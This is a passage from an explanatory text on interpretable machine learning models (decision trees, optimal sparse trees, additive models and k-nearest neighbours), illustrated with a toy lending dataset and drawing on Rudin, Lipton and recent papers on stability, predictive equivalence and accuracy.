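Exact ties are rare in large datasets, but near-ties have much the same effect. Without applicant A in the data, splitting at 47.5 would leave a weighted impurity of 0.214 and splitting at 32.5 would leave 0.229. The greedy algorithm would choose 47.5 and split on late payments next. The resulting tree would classify all seven remaining applicants correctly and refuse Q. If H were missing instead, the two impurities would swap, and the algorithm would produce the 32.5 tree, which accepts Q. Neither A nor H is much like Q, since A earned less than half as much and H earned 28,000 more.

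A small change near the root can alter everything below it, because each later split depends on which cases reach its node. The lecture slides *CART Advantages & Disadvantages*, from Introduction to Machine Learning, give an example with 699 breast tumours. Leaving one tumour out of the training data produced a very different-looking tree but changed the predictions for only 17 tumours (2.4%), so the explanations changed far more than the predictions did.

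*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) attributes the instability of decision trees to the fact that many different trees are about equally accurate, so a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen. The paper describes a physician whose model is retrained as new patients arrive. If the new tree looks nothing like the old one, it is hard to see what the physician has learned from either. Bertsimas and Digalakis doubt that a model that changes this easily can provide trustworthy knowledge of the underlying problem, even though Breiman once gave trees an A+ for interpretability.

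Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, makes predictions steadier, but a prediction no longer follows a single path. Bertsimas and Digalakis keep a single tree. They measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths and comparing the ranges and predictions of the matched paths, then use this distance to pick stable trees from a collection. In six medical case studies, this improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%. They call the loss small, but it might matter to a hospital.

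### Searching over whole trees

The two roots tie only if we judge each by its immediate result. If we compare finished trees, the 32.5 root is better, because it leads to a tree with three leaves and no errors. One way to make this comparison precise is to give every tree a cost:

cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ says how much accuracy an extra leaf has to buy. An optimal sparse tree is one with the lowest possible cost. For the lender's records:

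| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Cost if λ = 0.05 | Cost if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Income at 32.5 only | 1 | 2 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 32.5 tree | 0 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 47.5 tree | 1 | 3 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| 47.5 tree with a third question | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The 32.5 tree is the best of these as long as λ is below 0.125, the share of the data that one applicant represents. Above that, the penalty for another leaf is larger than the reduction in error from classifying one more applicant correctly.

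CART used an objective of this form in 1984, but only for pruning. It grows a large tree greedily, then removes branches that reduce the error by less than the penalty for their extra leaves, with the penalty set by cross-validation. Pruning cannot change the root split, so if the greedy step started at 47.5, pruning cannot produce the tree that starts at 32.5.

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm for yes-or-no features. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced its successor, GOSDT, which turns each continuous feature into yes-or-no features, one for every midpoint between neighbouring values. GOSDT uses two ideas to keep the search manageable.

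One technique GOSDT uses is to break the search for the best tree into smaller problems. The best tree for a set of cases is either a single leaf or a split followed by the best tree for each of the two resulting groups. Different sequences of questions often isolate the same cases, and GOSDT solves the problem for those cases only once.

The other idea is to discard trees without building them. For every set of cases, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the best tree for that set. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the program has found the 32.5 tree, with a cost of 0.15. It can then ignore every tree with four or more leaves, because the leaves alone add at least 0.20 to the cost. It can also ignore every tree with two or more leaves and an error, because the cost is at least 0.225. When the bounds for the full dataset meet, no tree can have a lower cost than the best one found.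 If someone stops the program early, the gap between the bounds shows how far from optimal the current tree could be.

Greedy splitting can fall much further short of the best tree than it does in the lender's case. The two drugs that each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out are an example. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either drug leaves two groups in which half the patients recover, so the impurity stays at 0.5. A greedy program may then stop, or split on an irrelevant feature that happens to look slightly better. A tree that splits on one drug and then on the other in both branches is correct for every patient. No additive model can represent this pattern, and greedy training may fail to find the tree that does.

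*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions in the top levels of the tree, assuming that greedy splits will complete the rest. It can then replace the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. In most of the experiments, the depth limit was five and the full search covered the top two levels. Looking even one level ahead would break the lender's tie, because the program would complete a tree from each root and find that only the 32.5 root leads to a perfect tree within two questions.

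This works because mistakes near the leaves, where few splits remain, matter less. Babbar and colleagues found that in sets of near-optimal trees, splits near the leaves were more often the greedy choice than splits near the root. SPLIT was often over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with almost no loss of accuracy. Babbar and colleagues also prove that for some datasets SPLIT is almost always right while a purely greedy tree does little better than guessing.

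Such datasets are probably unusual. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by an average of one to two percentage points, although the gap reached ten on some datasets. GOSDT works best with a small or medium number of features. An optimal tree is optimal only for the training data and the chosen penalty. The lender's records contain nobody quite like Q, and the 32.5 tree is preferred to the perfect four-leaf tree only because it has one leaf fewer. Bertsimas and Digalakis report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable.

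### Different questions, same predictions

The lender could also ask about late payments first. The tree would then predict default for anyone with two or more late payments, and for everyone else only if their income is 32.5 or less. It makes the same prediction as the 32.5 tree, which asks about income first, for every possible applicant. It also has the same number of leaves, so its cost is the same. But B, with an income of 25 and three late payments, is refused for low income by the income-first tree and for late payments by the other. Both reasons are true of the model and each is enough for a refusal, so the explanation B gets depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

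*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. The order of the conditions also affects how much of the prediction is credited to each feature. Molnar describes a way to turn a path into a sum of contributions by tracking how the average label changes at each step. Half of the past applicants repaid, so Q starts at 0.5. In the income-first tree, Q's income raises the average to 0.8 and Q's late payments raise it to 1, so they contribute 0.3 and 0.2. In the other tree, income contributes 0.33 and late payments 0.17.

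McTavish and colleagues remove the order by rewriting the tree as a short list of conditions. For the lender, the list would be:

- Repaid if income is above 32.5 and there are fewer than two late payments.
- Default if income is 32.5 or less.
- Default if there are two or more late payments.

The list also helps when information is missing. If an applicant has three late payments and an unknown income, the income-first tree cannot get past its root, but the last condition in the list is enough to predict default.

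Equivalent trees are common. On the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues enumerated the trees whose objective value was close to the minimum, and found about 12,800 on average, with only about 2,100 different sets of predictions among them. Any two of these sets differ for at least one person, but much of the apparent variety among good trees is only in how their conditions are arranged.

Rewriting a large tree in its shortest form can take a long time, but *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that checking whether two trees are equivalent takes only polynomial time. The program takes one path from each tree and, if the two paths end in different predictions, checks whether any case could satisfy both. If one could, the trees are not equivalent. The 32.5 and 47.5 trees are not equivalent because Q satisfies a path to repayment in one and a path to default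 in the other.

### Why the tree has to be shallow

A single prediction from a tree of depth ten is easy to follow, but the whole tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, is too large to take in. Lipton denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable and suggests that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar calls them very interpretable "as long as they are short", and the scikit-learn documentation recommends starting with a depth of three.

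Deep trees also have fewer training examples per leaf, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. The training set in the pneumonia study had about 9,900 patients. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, which would average fewer than ten patients and about one death each. Each prediction would still come with a precise-looking list of ten conditions, but little evidence would support it.

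Depth is only a rough guide to a tree's size. A lopsided tree of depth ten, in which every question leads to at least one leaf, has 11 leaves, fewer than the 16 of a full tree of depth four. Babbar and colleagues prefer to limit the number of leaves, and cite a study in which users rated deeper trees higher than shallower ones with the same number of leaves.

Some simple rules need a surprisingly large tree. Suppose a hospital diagnoses an invented disease by three rules:

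1. If the patient has a fever and a rash, diagnose the disease.
2. If the blood test is positive and the patient has had contact with a known case, diagnose the disease.
3. Otherwise, do not diagnose it.

A tree can start by checking for fever. Patients without a fever can qualify only through the blood test and contact, so the tree checks those next. For patients with a fever, it checks for the rash, and if they have none, they too can qualify only through the blood test and contact. The same two checks therefore appear in two places. The tree has six checks and seven leaves, and starting with a different check doesn't make it any smaller.

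The paths can also include irrelevant conditions. A patient with no fever, a positive test and a known contact gets an explanation that begins with "no fever", although a fever would not have changed the diagnosis. If the patient had a fever but no rash, the path would include two such conditions. McTavish and colleagues point to existing algorithms that remove redundant conditions from a path. These simplify individual explanations but do not shrink the tree. A third pair of symptoms would add one rule, but a tree built this way would grow from six questions to 14, and a fourth pair would take it to 30.

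The difficulty arises because a tree must test every case on the same first condition, while separate rules can each start with a different one. Trees are also inefficient when the outcome rises steadily with a feature, because they must approximate the slope with many small steps, where an additive model needs only one straight line.

### What a path shows and what it hides

In the tree that splits income at 32.5, Q's explanation is "income above 32.5 and fewer than two late payments". Anyone who meets both conditions gets the same prediction, whatever else is in their application. A sum of contributions doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a change in one feature could outweigh the rest.

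The path does not show how close Q is to a threshold. D, with an income of 35, and H, with 70, receive the same explanation, although D would not have got the loan with a slightly lower income. In Molnar's example, a price calculator splits houses at 100.5 square metres. It prices a house of 99 or 100 square metres at €200,000 and one of 101 at €205,000. Printing the threshold next to the applicant's value would show the distance, but not how well the data support that exact threshold. None of the lender's past applicants had an income between 30 and 35, so any cut-off in that range would fit the records equally well, and 32.5 is simply the midpoint.

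It can also be hard to tell from a path what would change the outcome. Molnar considers trees good at suggesting counterfactuals, because each condition seems to show what would have happened on the other side of the threshold. C, who has an income of 30 and one late payment, would indeed get the loan with an income of 33. B has the same path as C, a single condition about income, but would still be refused with an income of 33, because that branch has a further condition about late payments and B has three. B needs to see the other branches to find out which changes would help.

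Features that don't appear in the path are easy to misread too. The number of late payments makes no difference for B and C at their current incomes, but it matters as soon as their incomes rise. A feature can also be missing from the entire tree and still be closely related to the outcome. Loh calls this masking. If two features are highly correlated, the tree may use only one of them, and a reader may conclude that the other is unimportant. An additive model could split the credit between correlated features in many ways, while a tree may assign all of it to one.

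Missing values also complicate explanations of CART's predictions. When a case lacks the feature in a question, the program can use a surrogate question, which sorts the training cases in nearly the same way. In Therneau and Atkinson's example, a tree built from the records of 146 men with prostate cancer starts with the grade of the tumour. A question about another measure, the Gleason score, sends 126 of the men in the same direction. If a man's grade is missing and the program uses his Gleason score instead, an explanation that lists only the questions in the drawn tree would not describe how the model reached its prediction.

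### Branching on a shape function

Some recent decision trees use the curves of additive models, called shape functions. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) observe in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* that ordinary trees often have to test the same feature several times, which makes its overall effect hard to see. In their shape generalised trees, each node applies a shape function to one feature and sends the case left if the result is zero or less, and right otherwise. A single node can then separate several ranges of values, and a user can see from the curve which ranges go left and which go right.

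In Upadhya and Cohen's toy example, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while their new kind needs two nodes and a depth of two. They prove that the new trees can represent anything an ordinary tree can with the same number of nodes, and sometimes need far fewer. The training algorithm, ShapeCART, fits a small tree to each feature to find its curve, then picks the feature that reduces impurity most. It is still greedy, so it presumably has some of the same instability. Other versions use curves for pairs of features or send cases in three directions.

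Counting nodes understates how complex these trees are, because it leaves out the complexity of the curves. On the lender's records, a single node could classify all eight applicants correctly by predicting repayment for incomes between 32.5 and 40 or above 47.5, and default for all others. The lender would then refuse Q, whose income is 42, and the only evidence for refusing people with incomes between 40 and 47.5 is E, who had two late payments.

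## k-nearest neighbours: a prediction from similar cases

A decision tree sorts past applicants into fixed groups and gives everyone who lands in a group the same prediction. k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) instead makes a new group for each applicant, out of the k past applicants closest to that one. One formula covers both the majority vote for classification and the average for regression:

f(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

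Here y₁ to yₙ are the labels of the n stored cases, and each weight w is 1/k for the k nearest cases and 0 for the rest. If the lender codes repayment as 1 and default as 0, f(x) is the share of the neighbours who repaid, and the model predicts repayment when that share is above a half. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* uses this form to compare k-NN with related methods that also average the training labels but give closer cases larger weights. The weights in k-NN are the easiest to inspect because exactly k cases count, all equally.

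The training set is the model, because training produces no curves or thresholds. If the lender corrects a mistake in E's record, the model changes at once. To give an auditor the whole model, the lender would have to hand over all the records, along with k and the distance measure. A simple k-NN program does almost nothing until a new case arrives, and then compares it with every stored case. Additive models and trees take longer to train but then predict quickly.

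### Q's neighbours under two distance measures

The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. E's income differs from Q's by 3 (thousand) and E has one more late payment, so E's distance from Q is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2. This treats one late payment as equal to one thousand of income only because the lender records income in thousands. If the lender decides that a late payment should count as much as ten thousand of income, E's distance becomes √(3² + 10²) = 10.4.

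| Applicant | Outcome | Distance from Q, raw units | Distance from Q, one late payment = ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 22.0 | 24.2 |
| B | default | 17.1 | 26.2 |
| C | default | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| D | repaid | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| E | default | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| F | repaid | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| G | repaid | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| H | repaid | 28.0 | 28.0 |

With k = 3 and raw units, Q's neighbours are E, D and F. Two of them repaid, so the model predicts that Q will repay. With the second measure, the neighbours are E, C and D, and the model predicts that Q will default. C has one late payment, like Q, so C stays at a distance of 12.0, while D and F, who have none, move further away. Q's application and the eight records are the same in both cases.

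The prediction changes twice as we raise the value of a late payment from zero. It is repayment up to about 8,900 of income, default from there to about 27,800, and repayment above that, where the three nearest neighbours are the applicants with exactly one late payment. A common convention is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which here makes a late payment worth about 16,400 of income, so the prediction is default. The convention keeps the choice of units from affecting the prediction, but it has no special connection to credit risk. In an additive model or a tree, changing the unit of income would only relabel the axis of a curve or rescale a threshold.

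We have little basis in the data for choosing between the two measures. If we leave out each of the eight past applicants in turn and predict the outcome from the three nearest of the other seven, we get six right in raw units and five right with the second measure.

The choice of k matters as well:

| k | Prediction for Q, raw units | Prediction for Q, one late payment = ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
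| 1 | default | default |
| 3 | repaid | default |
| 5 | default | repaid |
| 7 | default | default |

E is the nearest applicant under both measures, so the prediction with k = 1 is default in both cases. With k = 7 only H, who repaid, is left out, and the remaining seven contain four defaults and three repayments. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the mathematics of learning from data, describes the trade-off in choosing k. With a small k the predictions can change abruptly from one point to the next, so they reflect chance variation in the data. With a very large k they barely change, and when k equals the number of stored cases everyone gets the same prediction.

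Even with an odd k, two stored cases can be equally far from the new one. In raw units, an applicant with an income of 40 and one late payment is equally close to D, who repaid, and E, who defaulted. Barceló and colleagues settle such ties by predicting the positive label if any valid choice of the k nearest cases gives it a majority. With k = 1, this applicant would get the loan, and the lender could point to D as the reason.

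### What a reader learns from the neighbours

Suppose the lender uses raw units and shows a loan officer the records of E, D and F. The officer learns which records produced the prediction and that the vote was two to one, with the closest applicant on the losing side. The lender could delete all five other records without changing Q's result. The officer can also check the three records for errors. If D had defaulted but a clerk had entered the outcome wrongly, correcting the error would change Q's prediction to default.

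The list does not include the distance measure. A model that left out late payments would produce the same three neighbours, and so would one that counted each late payment as 8,000 of income. The officer therefore can't tell whether Q's late payment mattered. Under the second measure, Q could not learn from the records of E, C and D that F repaid, was nearly as close as D, and would have reversed the vote if F had replaced C.

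The list of neighbours also doesn't show how close the decision was. In raw units, if Q's income were 40 instead of 42, C would replace F and the prediction would change to default. The officer can't tell this from the list, because C isn't on it. Under the second measure, an income of 43 would make F a neighbour and get Q the loan. Printing the distances and the next few applicants would help, but the reader would still need to know how the program calculated the distances. The main critique of calling k-NN interpretable starts from this dependence on the distance measure.

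### A guarantee about the procedure

Although the neighbours reveal little about why they count as similar, mathematicians know a good deal about how the procedure behaves in general. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, with unlimited data, the error rate of the one-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. If R* is the lowest possible rate and R₁ is the one-neighbour rate in the limit, then for two labels:

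R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

R* is usually above zero, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. The upper bound holds because, as the number of stored cases grows, the nearest one gets so close to the new case that both have practically the same chance of each label. If the less likely label has probability p, the best possible rule predicts the more likely label and is wrong with probability p. The one-neighbour rule is wrong when the new case and its neighbour have different labels. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 2p. Averaging over all possible cases gives the bound.

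*Statistical Learning Theory* works through an example in which every case has a 90% chance of a positive label, whatever its features. Always predicting "positive" is wrong 10% of the time. The one-neighbour rule is wrong about 18% of the time, however much data it has, because one stored case in ten has a negative label and the rule copies that label to new cases nearby, most of which are positive. With three neighbours the error falls to about 12%, and with 100 it is very close to 10%. Stone proved in 1977 that k-NN approaches the lowest possible error for every distribution of the data, as long as k keeps growing with the number of cases but its share of them shrinks to zero. Until then nobody knew whether any method could do this.

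According to *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014), Cover and Hart's proof required the probability of each label to vary continuously with the features, except at points that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave two proofs that need no such conditions.

This guarantee is an example of what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, because it applies to the learning procedure before anyone has seen the data. It doesn't help the lender choose a distance measure. With unlimited data, Q's nearest neighbours would be practically identical to Q whether a late payment counted as one thousand or ten thousand, so the bound holds for both measures. The measures disagree when there are only eight records, and the bound then applies to neither.

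### When all the distances are nearly equal

The argument for the bound depends on stored cases very close to the new one, and these become rare as the number of features grows. A second problem is that the distances become more alike.

Take two random points in a unit cube, where every feature is an independent number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared difference in one feature has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. With d features, the squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so its mean is d/6 and its standard deviation is √(7d/180). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

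√(7d/180) ÷ (d/6) ≈ 1.18/√d

| Number of features | Relative spread of squared distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 84% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% |

With two features, one pair of points can easily be many times further apart than another, but with 1,000, nearly every pair is about the same distance apart because large differences in some features and small ones in others add up to a similar total. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the general version of this result for independent features with the same distribution. When there are many features, the relative spread of the distance is about half that of the squared distance.

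Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that if the relative spread of distances shrinks to zero as features are added, the distance to the farthest stored case approaches the distance to the nearest. In their test with a million random points, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. Data in which every pair of features was correlated behaved almost the same as independent data, so correlation does not necessarily prevent this effect.

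They found a milder version in about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of the searches, at least half of the collection was within three times the distance of the nearest image. A k-NN program will still return k neighbours, and a reader who sees only those neighbours can't tell that thousands of other images were nearly as similar. Small errors can also change the list of neighbours. Lopez Fune points out that if a disturbance in the data shifts two similarity scores by more than the gap between them, the cases swap places. The lender's second measure puts C, D and F at 12.0, 12.2 and 12.8, which is why an extra thousand of income changes Q's result.

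The theorem does not cover all data with many features. When Beyer and colleagues generated points from only two underlying numbers, the distances behaved as they would with two features, however many features the data had. Neighbours also remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the new case falls inside one of them. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a converse result from 2009 that if the relative spread does not shrink to zero, the nearest and farthest cases remain distinguishable in a large enough database. The paper observes that search engines successfully find neighbours among vectors with hundreds or thousands of learned features, which suggests that such data have structure that random points lack. The number of columns in a lender's spreadsheet is therefore a poor guide to whether neighbours are meaningful, and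 comparing the nearest distance with a typical one is a better check.

### Precedents and past patients

When the neighbours are meaningful, they offer a kind of explanation that many professions already use. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* notes that people in medicine and law check decisions by comparing them with past cases. Comparison can also be easy when the features are unreadable. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a one-neighbour model correctly labels a handwritten 4 because the closest stored image is also a 4. People can easily compare the two pictures, though few could make sense of the 784 pixel values.

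Q could challenge a refusal as a lawyer challenges a precedent, by arguing that the earlier cases differ from the present one in ways that matter more than the similarities. For example, Q could object that E had two late payments and that C earned 12,000 less. The loan officer could also open the files on E and C and find facts that weren't in the model's data, such as an illness just before the default. An additive model's sum of contributions or a decision tree's path of conditions doesn't identify any particular file to check.

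However, a judge usually gives reasons, which help later courts decide which facts of the case were important. The lender's records contain only features and outcomes, so the distance measure determines which similarities count, using the same weights for every applicant. Unlike E's default, which is an event, a precedent is also a decision that later courts may have to follow.

Medicine is the closer parallel, because a doctor who remembers a similar patient uses that patient's outcome as evidence, much as k-NN does. In the pneumonia data, the nearest neighbours of a new patient with asthma might well be asthma patients who survived, and k-NN would then predict a low risk of death, repeating the pattern that worried the researchers. But a doctor who looked up those patients' full records could catch the mistake, because the records would probably show that the patients had gone straight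 to intensive care.

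## Why these models are treated as standard examples

Additive models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours have so little in common that the case for calling all three interpretable cannot rest on how any one of them works. It usually rests on four claims, which seldom appear together in one place:

1. The explanation is the model's own computation, so it cannot misreport how the model reached its prediction.
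2. A person can take in the whole model, a part of it, or at least a single prediction.
3. The inputs mean something to the reader.
4. On tabular data, these models give up little accuracy.

### The explanation is the computation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for the first claim. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. If a post-hoc explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, so the two must differ on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of those.

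A second model built to explain a first can match its predictions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An analyst could imitate its predictions quite well with a second model that uses race, and then tell a defendant that race was the reason, although the original model never received race as an input. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. They fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. An additive model or a decision tree can be explained without a second model, so this kind of error cannot arise.

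Rudin's argument doesn't hold for every post-hoc explanation. Suppose someone proves that a neural network with 20 features accepts every applicant with an income of 60 and no late payments, whatever the other 18 features are. Those two values are a sufficient reason for the prediction. The statement covers too few applicants for the lender to use it in place of the network, but it is exactly true of the network. But popular methods such as LIME don't attempt such proofs, so Rudin's warning applies to most of the explanations that people receive.

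Even where the claim holds, an explanation from an interpretable model can mislead, because people usually see only part of the computation, such as one path of a tree or a list of three neighbours. That part cannot contradict the model, but B's path in the income-first tree was misleading because it mentioned only a low income. An explanation can also describe the model accurately but the world poorly, as the asthma term in the pneumonia study did. Rudin says explicitly that "explanation" here means an understanding of how the model works.

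### Small enough to take in

Lipton's objection to deep trees applies to every family of models, because size matters more than family. A compact neural network may also be more transparent than a linear model with very many features or an unwieldy list of rules. The two drugs that cancel each other out provide an example of such a network. Let a and b be 1 if the patient takes the first and second drug, and 0 otherwise:

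h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

The score is 0 for a patient who takes neither drug, 1 for a patient who takes one, and 2 − 2 = 0 for a patient who takes both. An ordinary neural network with two hidden units computes this score, and a reader can check all four cases in a minute, whereas a regression with 500 features needs 500 multiplications for each prediction.

Defenders of the standard examples can treat "a decision tree" as shorthand for a tree small enough to understand. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, but recommends sparsity for structured data because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. One of Rudin's examples is a complete model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,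 and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of items, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error. The three rules use only age, sex and number of prior offences, which a defendant could check in seconds.

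When a problem needs a larger model, the claim that people can understand the model has to be limited to its parts or to single predictions. Rudin describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, such as a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments. The model could fill several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one ground that applies. This relies on Rudin's assumption that the lender has to justify only refusals. To explain an acceptance, the lender would have to show that none of the hundreds of grounds applied.

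*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* mentions that additive models also become harder to read part by part when there are more than two possible outcomes. If the lender distinguishes on-time repayment, late repayment and default, each feature needs a curve for each outcome, so 20 features need 60 curves. A rising curve no longer guarantees a rising probability, because the scores for the other outcomes may rise faster.

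Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, assign each family to one of Lipton's three senses of transparency. They also limited the size of the models in their experiments:

| Model | Sense of transparency | Reason for the assignment | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Simulatability | A person can trace a shallow tree | Depth of at most six |
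| Additive model | Decomposability | A person can inspect each shape function separately | At most two interaction terms in an explainable boosting machine |
| k-nearest neighbours | Algorithmic transparency | The nearest stored cases fully determine the prediction | k of at most 100, or a fifth of the cases if that is fewer |

Each model therefore passes a different test, and some of the limits are generous. A full tree of depth six has 63 questions and 64 leaves. Few people would read 100 neighbours to understand one prediction.

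Billa and colleagues also apply a slightly different test to k-NN from Lipton's, which concerns the learning procedure. Their test is whether anyone can scrutinise the mathematical steps from input to output. A neural network with published weights would also pass, since its weights and the input fully determine its prediction. Billa and colleagues anticipate the objection that k-NN offers only local explanations. They reply that its explanations involve no approximation, that the distance measure shows each feature's influence, and that a person could in principle understand the whole model by examining the stored cases. Nobody could do this in practice for a bank with millions of records.

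### Inputs that mean something

A model can be small and fully open and still explain very little. For example, a decision tree of depth three that classifies images of handwritten digits from their raw pixels tests the brightness of at most seven of the 784 pixels. Its explanation for a 4 might be that the pixel in row 14, column 15 is bright, the one in row 20, column 12 is dark, and the one in row 8, column 17 is bright. A reader could check all three pixels and learn nothing about what makes the image a 4. If the digit were moved one pixel to the right, a person would see the same digit, but the tree might reach a different leaf.

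The tree would also be inaccurate. With eight leaves, it can never predict at least two of the ten digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80% if all ten are equally common. More leaves would improve accuracy, but the conditions would be just as obscure. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and thinks researchers have to define interpretability separately for each domain. k-NN works better here because readers can compare whole pictures.

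Restricting the claim to tables whose columns have plain meanings makes it a claim about the data rather than the model. A random forest trained on income and late payments has inputs as meaningful as those of the lender's additive model. A reader needs meaningful inputs to understand a tree or a shape function, but they give no reason to prefer either to a black box.

A feature with a clear name can mislead too. Lipton cites the credit scores of FICO, an American company that used logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. One feature is the applicant's debt ratio, which people can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. The ratio then no longer means what a loan officer would take it to mean. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy.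 That is good advice for designers, but it doesn't help someone interpret an existing score.

### Little accuracy lost

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, responds that Breiman was probably thinking only of linear models and greedily trained trees, not optimised trees or additive models with curves.

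Rudin's examples come from several fields. In 2018 FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, told Breiman about a scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data.

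Readable models can lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came after power engineers looked at the logistic regression models and helped the team find problems in the data.

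Rudin worked on or selected these cases. Broader comparisons support the same conclusion, with more qualifications. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use. For a lender with a million applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy amounts to 10,000 decisions.

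Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues add that black-box models performed best on 14 of the 20 datasets, though usually by a small margin. A lender who picks an additive model will therefore probably lose a little accuracy, but may lose none.

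Kruschel and colleagues also scored interpretability itself and gave decision trees a low score. Billa and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the criteria, which were taken from earlier work by Sudjianto and Zhang. Models tend to score higher on such criteria if they are additive, linear and smooth. That would explain the result, because a tree's predictions jump at every threshold and the effect of one feature depends on earlier splits. An index that counted the conditions behind a prediction would rank a shallow tree near the top. Billa and colleagues therefore compare interpretability only within a family, by counting the nodes of trees or the nonzero coefficients of linear models.

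Their own study, the larger of the two, covers 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with numerical labels and 79 with yes-or-no labels. For the numerical labels, they measured R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model accounts for. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. An additive neural network and a polynomial regression came next. Decision trees and k-NN were less accurate overall, and their results varied widely between datasets. Plain linear models ranked last.

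The methods had no stable ranking on the yes-or-no datasets. EBMs did slightly better overall and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which of two methods would win from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlap. This worked for numerical labels but mostly failed for yes-or-no labels. A lender who wants to predict whether a borrower will repay therefore has to compare several methods.

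The study also compared greedy decision trees with the optimal sparse trees that GOSDT produces. The optimal trees were much smaller and predicted about as well, but took up to a hundred times longer to train. These results fit poorly with Rudin's statement that there is a world of difference between a CART tree and an optimised one. The experiments may have slightly limited the optimal trees' accuracy, because the penalty required each extra leaf to correct at least 1% of the training cases. Still, the main benefit of optimising a tree seems to be that the tree is easier to read.

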